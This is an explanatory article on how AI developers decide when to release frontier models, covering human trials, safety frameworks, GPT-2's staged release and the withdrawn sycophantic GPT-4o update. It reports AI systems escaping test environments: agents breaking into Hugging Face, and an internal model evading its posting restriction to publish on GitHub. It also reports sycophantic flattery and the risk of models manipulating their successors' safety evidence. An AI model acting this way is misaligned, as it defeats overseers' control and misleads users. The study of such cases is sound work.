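# Human trials of advanced AI systems and the decision to delay release until there is evidence

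## The gates between a finished model and the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The companies that build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rarely release a new one to the public as soon as its training ends. They first run automated tests on it, then let their own staff use it, then a few selected outsiders, and finally the public. A gate is a decision point between these steps that a model must pass before a new group of people may use it or be exposed to it.

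Some of the evidence for those decisions comes from software, but some can come only from human trials, which are planned tests of an AI system's effects in which people use the system or are exposed to it. These trials can take months, and developers often release new models faster than that, so a developer who wants the results before deciding must be willing to delay a release. Since 2019, developers have sometimes held models back and sometimes released them without the results.

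### From training to general release

The usual order looks like this, though the steps overlap in practice.

| Step | Who or what is newly exposed | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Research staff, and any outside system the model can reach | Will the test environment hold the model? |
| Automated evaluation | Nobody new | How close is the model to a dangerous ability? |
| Internal deployment | Employees, company code and data, later models | Can the model have wide access without doing damage? |
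| Outside testing | Invited experts, government evaluators | What have the developer's own tests missed? |
| Limited release | Selected customers | Do the safeguards hold in real use? |
| General release | The public, including people who never use the model | Do the benefits justify the risk that remains? |

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Models now write and run code while they train, so they can affect outside systems even at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a public account of its safeguards, describes frontier training with no live internet access and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from internal deployment to outside users.

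In automated evaluations, staff give the model sets of tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and compare its scores with a level fixed in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for these decisions, testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting tools they have, because a determined misuser would try to get both. OpenAI still treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

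Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It involves few people, but the access is extensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger that a model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic has since added a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones.

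Outside testers often start before internal deployment is complete. In a company report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 external "red teamers", people who deliberately attack a system to find its faults, tested its GPT-4o model before launch. They came from 29 countries and had access for several months to versions at different stages of training.

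Limited release gives access only to selected outside users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and planned to admit all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. A limited release may stay limited, whereas in a staged release the developer plans several steps towards wider access and leaves time between them to observe effects.

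General release is the hardest step to reverse. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because anyone who downloaded them keeps a copy.

In the United States, the developer usually decides whether a model passes each of these gates. In August 2026 the federal government was working on a process for evaluating models before release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* listed basic questions that companies still could not get answered, including how long a review would take and who would have access to the models. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily when it delayed Astra, its next flagship model. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let regulators block commercial releases, as well as internal training or deployment,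 if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Three kinds of human trial

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, to find out whether access to the model lets them do something they otherwise could not. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The volunteers had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five were randomly assigned to use OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone.

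The task took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished it, compared with one of the five without. The researchers say the study was too small for this two-person difference to be statistically significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The pilot does show that such a measurement is possible, but the researchers warn that studies of this kind can take months to plan and run. Their results appeared in December 2025, about a year after the full release of o1. A trial on that schedule comes too late to inform the decision to release the model it tested, though it can inform decisions about later models.

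After a staged or partial release, the developer can observe what real users do with the system, including uses and failures that nobody thought to test. Weeks may be enough to catch a common fault, but observation can last longer; the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model in 2019 ran for nine months. Far more people can be observed this way than in any laboratory. But there is usually no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the model caused a harm or was merely in use when the harm occurred. Early users may also be a poor guide to later ones, since the way vetted security professionals use a chatbot will not reveal much about how a lonely teenager uses it.

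A clinical trial uses the system with patients to test whether their care or health is better, or at least no worse, than under ordinary treatment. Such trials take at least months and often years, because medicine moves from small safety studies to large comparisons and some outcomes take a long time to appear. An uplift trial in which doctors work through written cases cannot replace a clinical trial, because a model may improve doctors' answers on paper without helping their patients.

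The three designs also differ in who bears the risk. In a laboratory, researchers can substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one, as the Los Alamos group did, and stop as soon as something goes wrong. With observation after release, the harm falls on the people being observed.

### Consent and review

Research ethics has two main safeguards for people in that position, informed consent and review boards. Informed consent means that participants learn what a study involves and its risks before agreeing to take part, and that they may withdraw. A review board is a committee that examines the plan before anyone enrols and can demand changes or refuse permission. American universities and hospitals call theirs institutional review boards. In the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, their laboratory's board gave approval in advance, and every volunteer gave written consent and completed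 safety training.

Much of what AI developers do falls outside this system, at least in the United States. The Common Rule, the main federal rule on human subjects, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A company paying for its own uplift trial may therefore have no legal duty to submit it to a board. Trials of drugs and medical devices are an exception because the Food and Drug Administration's own rules apply whoever pays. Romero-Severson and colleagues note the gap for research without federal money and recommend seeking formal review anyway, partly because it makes such research more legitimate.

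A product launch falls even further outside the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that releases a model and watches how people use it can call that running a service rather than doing research. Its users accept terms of service, which is much weaker than giving informed consent. A new chatbot can therefore reach millions of people without the kind of committee that looked after the interests of ten volunteers growing harmless bacteria.

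There is a sensible case for some of this gap. Most software updates carry little risk, and if every one needed a review board, developers would ship fewer fixes as well as fewer faults. That argument weakens as uncertainty about a model's effects grows, and such uncertainty is the usual reason for a staged release.

### How a finding becomes a halt

Most releases do not need approval from an outside body, so the developer's own rules mainly govern them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found such policies at twelve companies in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions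 for halting development.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a conventional rule. It tracks three areas of ability (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement) and concerns only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Every covered model goes through the automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can include human trials, and OpenAI lists laboratory studies in biology as one example. The group then judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. Company leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

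Human trials are optional at OpenAI, even though only a human trial can directly measure one of the company's thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In practice, OpenAI uses automated tests to assess this uplift unless its Safety Advisory Group asks for more. The company's reason is that it releases models more often than before and needs tests that can keep up.

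A High finding blocks external release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. After a Critical finding, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it must have adequate safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

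What counts as adequate is much less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the framework's attention to internal deployment but objected that it hardly specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Later events partly support this objection. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, the update was still only planned, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company had nonetheless slowed work on Astra and tightened security around it. This was precautionary treatment, in which a developer applies the safeguards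 for a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed that threshold.

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.0, which METR's comparison covers, has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (the pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend). The last two matter as much for a company's own use of a model as for the public's. METR lists DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both deployment and development. By METR's definition, these conditions apply when a dangerous ability emerges before the appropriate safeguards can be put in place, so work could continue once those safeguards were ready.

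Under its current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Even then, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what other companies are doing.

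If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions match theirs. A finding about biological weapons does not by itself require Anthropic to stop, but the company commits to maintaining strong protections against that danger and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the rule does not cover.

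The delay ends either when there is evidence of safety or when a rival catches up. The second condition is odd, because a rival's progress does not make Anthropic's model safer.

For internal deployment, Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure. If it determines that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

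### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pledge

Anthropic's rule was once much simpler. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that in 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. It left some room for judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if the company could not apply the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge.

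Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

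One of the people behind the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release. The post argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that many readers had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the comments objected that the policy could have stated directly that the commitment was conditional, if it always had been. The critic said it had read as unconditional and called the change to a conditional one "massive".

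The critic seems right about the size of the change. A company that reserves the right to amend a promise has still promised something, because amending it in public loses trust and invites this kind of argument. Under the new text, Anthropic can go ahead without breaking or amending anything. Uncertainty now also favours continuing, because the delay clauses require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

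Competition is still a real concern, and OpenAI has a clause for it too. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI therefore stops by default and may relax that requirement because of competition, whereas Anthropic continues by default and has a duty to stop only under certain competitive conditions.

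Both texts leave a company free to wait when no rule requires it. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. That freedom matters in practice, but it gives outsiders little to check in advance. They can see that a company has waited and read its reasons, but they cannot point to a finding that would have compelled it to wait.

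## The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known delay of a language model's release came four years before any company had a safety framework. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a few sentences, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, though a good result often took several tries and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

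OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the decision to hold GPT-2 back an experiment and admitted that the company was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss what such models might do.

### Four releases

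OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up its weights.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
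| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection model, and a description of GPT-2's known biases |

Early documents give the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the models are the same. The date of the last release comes from Synced (2019), an AI news site.

This schedule did not exist in February, when OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The company adopted the term "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review reported, and began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners in AI and security.

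OpenAI wanted to know how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human work this took, how soon others would build and publish similar models, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. It also weighed the demand for beneficial uses. By August it had four outside research partners. Cornell University was studying how susceptible readers were to generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was testing for bias, and the University of Texas was examining whether detectors still worked after someone had trained the model further on specialised texts.

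### What the studies found

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes three experiments on how readers respond to news stories written by GPT-2. Brundage worked at OpenAI, so the research was not fully independent of the company. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 one or two sentences to continue, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how credible the stories were. The first round, in July 2019, had 125 people for each story. One group read a real New York Times story about North Korea for comparison.

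Early results from the Cornell work were ready by August. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the generated samples, to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

For the final release, OpenAI relied on a comparison of how credible readers found three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion version 6.91. OpenAI considered the last increase, of 0.19 points, small and wrote that the results made it more inclined to release the full model. The researchers surveyed people about the three versions on different dates, so that difference could partly reflect who happened to answer.

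The full study by Kreps and colleagues, published a year after the final release, also found that reading generated stories did little to change people's views on policy. This is reassuring about one kind of harm, but propagandists may have other aims. In an article about the study, Brookings, a Washington think tank, said that the Russian organisation behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 American election was trying to entrench attitudes rather than change them.

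OpenAI trained a separate model to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. This detector caught about 95% of the generated samples, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

That gap matters a great deal when most articles are genuine. If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of 100,000 articles, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 950 of the generated articles but also flag 4,950 genuine ones, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag only 99.

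OpenAI was also watching for misuse of the smaller versions. By November it had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing it and no actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that an extremist group could misuse the model, by training versions of it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

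The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Anyone with the weights could run GPT-2 on their own computer, where OpenAI could not see what they did. The detection results suggest that the output would also have been hard to recognise afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Whether a finding could have stopped the final release

In August 2019, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change this plan. A large spam campaign that investigators had traced to GPT-2 would presumably have been enough. But OpenAI never specified how much misuse would change the plan, or how convincing the model's text would have to be to do so.

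The unfavourable results had little visible effect. In the August post that released the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that the credibility research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November its detector was still much less accurate than OpenAI had thought necessary. OpenAI treated this partly as a reason to publish, because detectors were more accurate when trained on a larger model's output, and outside researchers needed the full model to produce such output.

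Another problem is that OpenAI compared the full model's credibility score with that of the largest version already available, so it had to justify an increase of only 0.19 points. The increase from the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases without considering whether it would have approved the total increase.

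By November, withholding GPT-2 would not have achieved much, because other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it was keeping to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. If a partner had reported something alarming in October, OpenAI could have kept GPT-2 private, but people could have obtained a similar model elsewhere. The last stage therefore does not seem to have been a test that GPT-2 was likely to fail.

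### The dispute over withholding the model

Criticism began almost at once. The day after the announcement, the machine-learning site fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for release because that side of the question had received little careful attention. The post left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. Others were harsher. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had invited criticism by demonstrating the model to a few news outlets when most researchers could not examine it.

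The staged release also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, another tool for making fakes. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Evidence from the following nine months partly supports both sides. Readers did find GPT-2's stories credible, but nobody reported a campaign that used them.

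To give researchers access to the full model before its public release, OpenAI shared it with partners under a legal agreement. This allowed some outside study, but OpenAI still chose who examined its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

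One objection to the staged release was that withholding a model is pointless if others can build it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet made a full-size version public. Hugging Face had decided against releasing its large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back the largest versions of Grover, their fake news generator.

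The delay held for about six months, but only because other developers chose similar restraint. A developer may get far less time. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research into social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

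### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's experience with releases like this one led to a broader approach it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, learns from how people use each one, and improves its safeguards for the next. Unlike in a staged release, OpenAI uses every model to prepare for later ones.

The strongest case for gradual release is based on the difficulty of predicting a new technology's effects. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it very difficult to plan without experience of real use. A developer that keeps a model in the laboratory can test only for the problems its staff think of, and the public will find others. It is better to find them while models are still fairly weak and mistakes do less damage. Gradual releases also let governments and other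 institutions adjust their rules as they see what the technology does. If a developer instead waits to release one extremely capable system, everyone has to adapt at once and may have only one chance to get it right.

People later disagreed about whether GPT-2 was an early example of this approach or a departure from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected in March 2025 that this got the history wrong. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of its reasoning had assumed a sudden leap. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would delay a release only if there were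 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise "just keep shipping".

Brundage's historical argument is the stronger one. The 2019 announcement justifies the delay by citing fake news, abuse and spam, all of which a model far below human level could make worse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He may be right that the danger was small. But OpenAI did not know how the next nine months would turn out when it made the decision, so the harmless outcome does not show that waiting was a mistake.

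The more serious objection to iterative deployment is that people can learn from use only if they notice the harm, connect it to the model, and can reverse it. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have recalled GPT-2's weights once they were published. And if a future model helps someone create a virus that causes an outbreak, withdrawing the model will not end the outbreak.

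Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and he doubted that this would always be true of OpenAI's models. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, experience with the predecessor may be little guide to the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, went further and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

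OpenAI accepts part of this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it commits to changing its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifts, and it has since mentioned limiting some models to trusted users or controlled settings. But it is hard to know when the balance has shifted. If the first clear sign would be an irreversible disaster, the developer needs evidence from outside public use.

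*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's current doctrine as a combination of testing before deployment, close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. One of its examples shows both the benefits and the shortcomings of limited use. OpenAI had told an internal model working on a public programming contest to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, and posted the results on GitHub, a public code site. Staff quickly closed the submission, but several other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

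## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

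The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks, including a human trial. The company released it partly because the trial's result was favourable.

### What OpenAI changed and what it checked

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and outsiders don't have the training records needed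 to check it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated "offline" evaluations, which involve no users, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

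Expert testers also talked to the new version. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

The company therefore had good scores, but a few testers were uneasy. It launched because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer's commentary on the episode, says the biggest mistake was to give the automated evaluations and user tests more weight than the testers' judgment. That seems right, but the testers had not identified the fault, and a company that cancelled every update over a vague misgiving would cancel many harmless ones. OpenAI could have taken another week to find out what was bothering the testers. It expected the update to be fairly subtle,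 so users would have lost little by waiting.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

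### Why the user test favoured flattery

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some of its users to either the current version of a product or a new one, then compares the two groups' responses. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the product. Drug trials use the same logic, so an A/B test is a human trial, though its participants seldom know they are in one.

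OpenAI's test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use. These mostly show whether people like an answer at the time. Someone whose chatbot praises a rash decision may press thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later, after the test has ended. Usage is no better as a warning, because someone becoming dependent on a chatbot will use it more. The test was also a poor check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn the same kind of approval that the test measured.

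A later experiment showed how strong this bias can be. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

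An average approval rate can also hide serious harm to a small number of users. Suppose a company tests an update on 10,000 users and keeps another 10,000 on the old version. In the old group 70% approve of the answers, and in the new group 75% do. But the update also seriously harms one user in a thousand, or ten people in the test, perhaps by encouraging a delusion. Even if all ten would otherwise have approved and now disapprove, they lower the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the update still looks like a large improvement. At the same rate, releasing it to 500 million people would seriously harm 500,000 of them.

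A larger A/B test would estimate the approval rate more precisely without making cases of serious harm easier to see. The company has to count those cases separately and keep counting long enough for them to occur.

### Trials that last for weeks

OpenAI had already helped run a longer trial, with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), released a month before the update, describes how participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Every week they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

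The differences between groups were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who used text, and those who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. People who had personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a four-point scale, than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. The researchers adjusted these figures for time spent with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so the results are less reliable than unadjusted comparisons between the randomly assigned groups would have been.

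Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use, a typical amount of variation between participants, was associated with 0.10 points more dependence and 0.03 points more loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so the link with loneliness may simply reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more.

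The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people better or worse off. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study, and anyone who stopped because the conversations upset them would be missing from the results. Participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the researchers learned little about people who spend hours with a chatbot. They did show that a developer can measure emotional dependence over a month, but OpenAI did not use this method to test the April update.

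The best trial from 2026 is another study by Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford, Stanford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It comes closer to the fault that OpenAI missed, because the researchers varied sycophancy itself. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

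That is a modest difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was only an exploratory measure. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not reduce the time people spent with others or worsen their mood. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. The effect was no stronger among people with weak social ties, which suggests that protecting only users who seem isolated would not prevent it.

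The strongest evidence on emotional attachment is slightly older. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Yet people with the warm versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health had not improved.

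The researchers saw a sign of dependency when a person liked the chatbot less over time but found it harder to part from. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. That rate is far higher than the one in a thousand in the invented example, but the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and nobody has shown how often it leads to serious harm.

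*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a more reassuring 21-day trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But each group had only about 90 people, so the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

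### What a gate for slow harm would need

Four weeks seems a sensible minimum for a trial before release. Kirk and colleagues also tested people who had a single session, and a month later those who had talked to a warm version were no keener on AI companionship than the others. In the longer trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A shorter trial could therefore miss changes in both attitudes to companionship and sadness at parting. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, about one every ten weeks, so a four-week trial would have slowed it down but still allowed regular updates.

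A four-week trial would still be too short to detect harm that develops over a year, and longer studies tend to lose more participants. Fewer than half of those who enrolled in the trial by OpenAI and MIT completed four weeks. A developer could keep some users on the old version after a release and continue comparing the two groups, though it would have to work hard to stay in touch with those who stopped using the product.

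The number of people a trial needs depends on the kind of harm. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Detecting a rare harm takes far more people. If five people in a thousand would have a serious crisis during the trial anyway, and the new version raises that to six, the trial needs about 86,000 people in each group for the same chance of detection. OpenAI has enough users for this, but it would find it harder to learn who had a crisis, because most crises happen outside the chat and the people worst affected may be the least likely to answer a survey.

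A trial of that size also raises an ethical problem, because the new version would have seriously harmed about 86 people by the time the trial ended. It makes more sense to begin with a few thousand volunteers and look for common early signs such as growing dependence, then admit more people only if those signs stay below a limit set in advance. But this approach relies on the early signs to predict the serious harm, and researchers have not yet established that they do.

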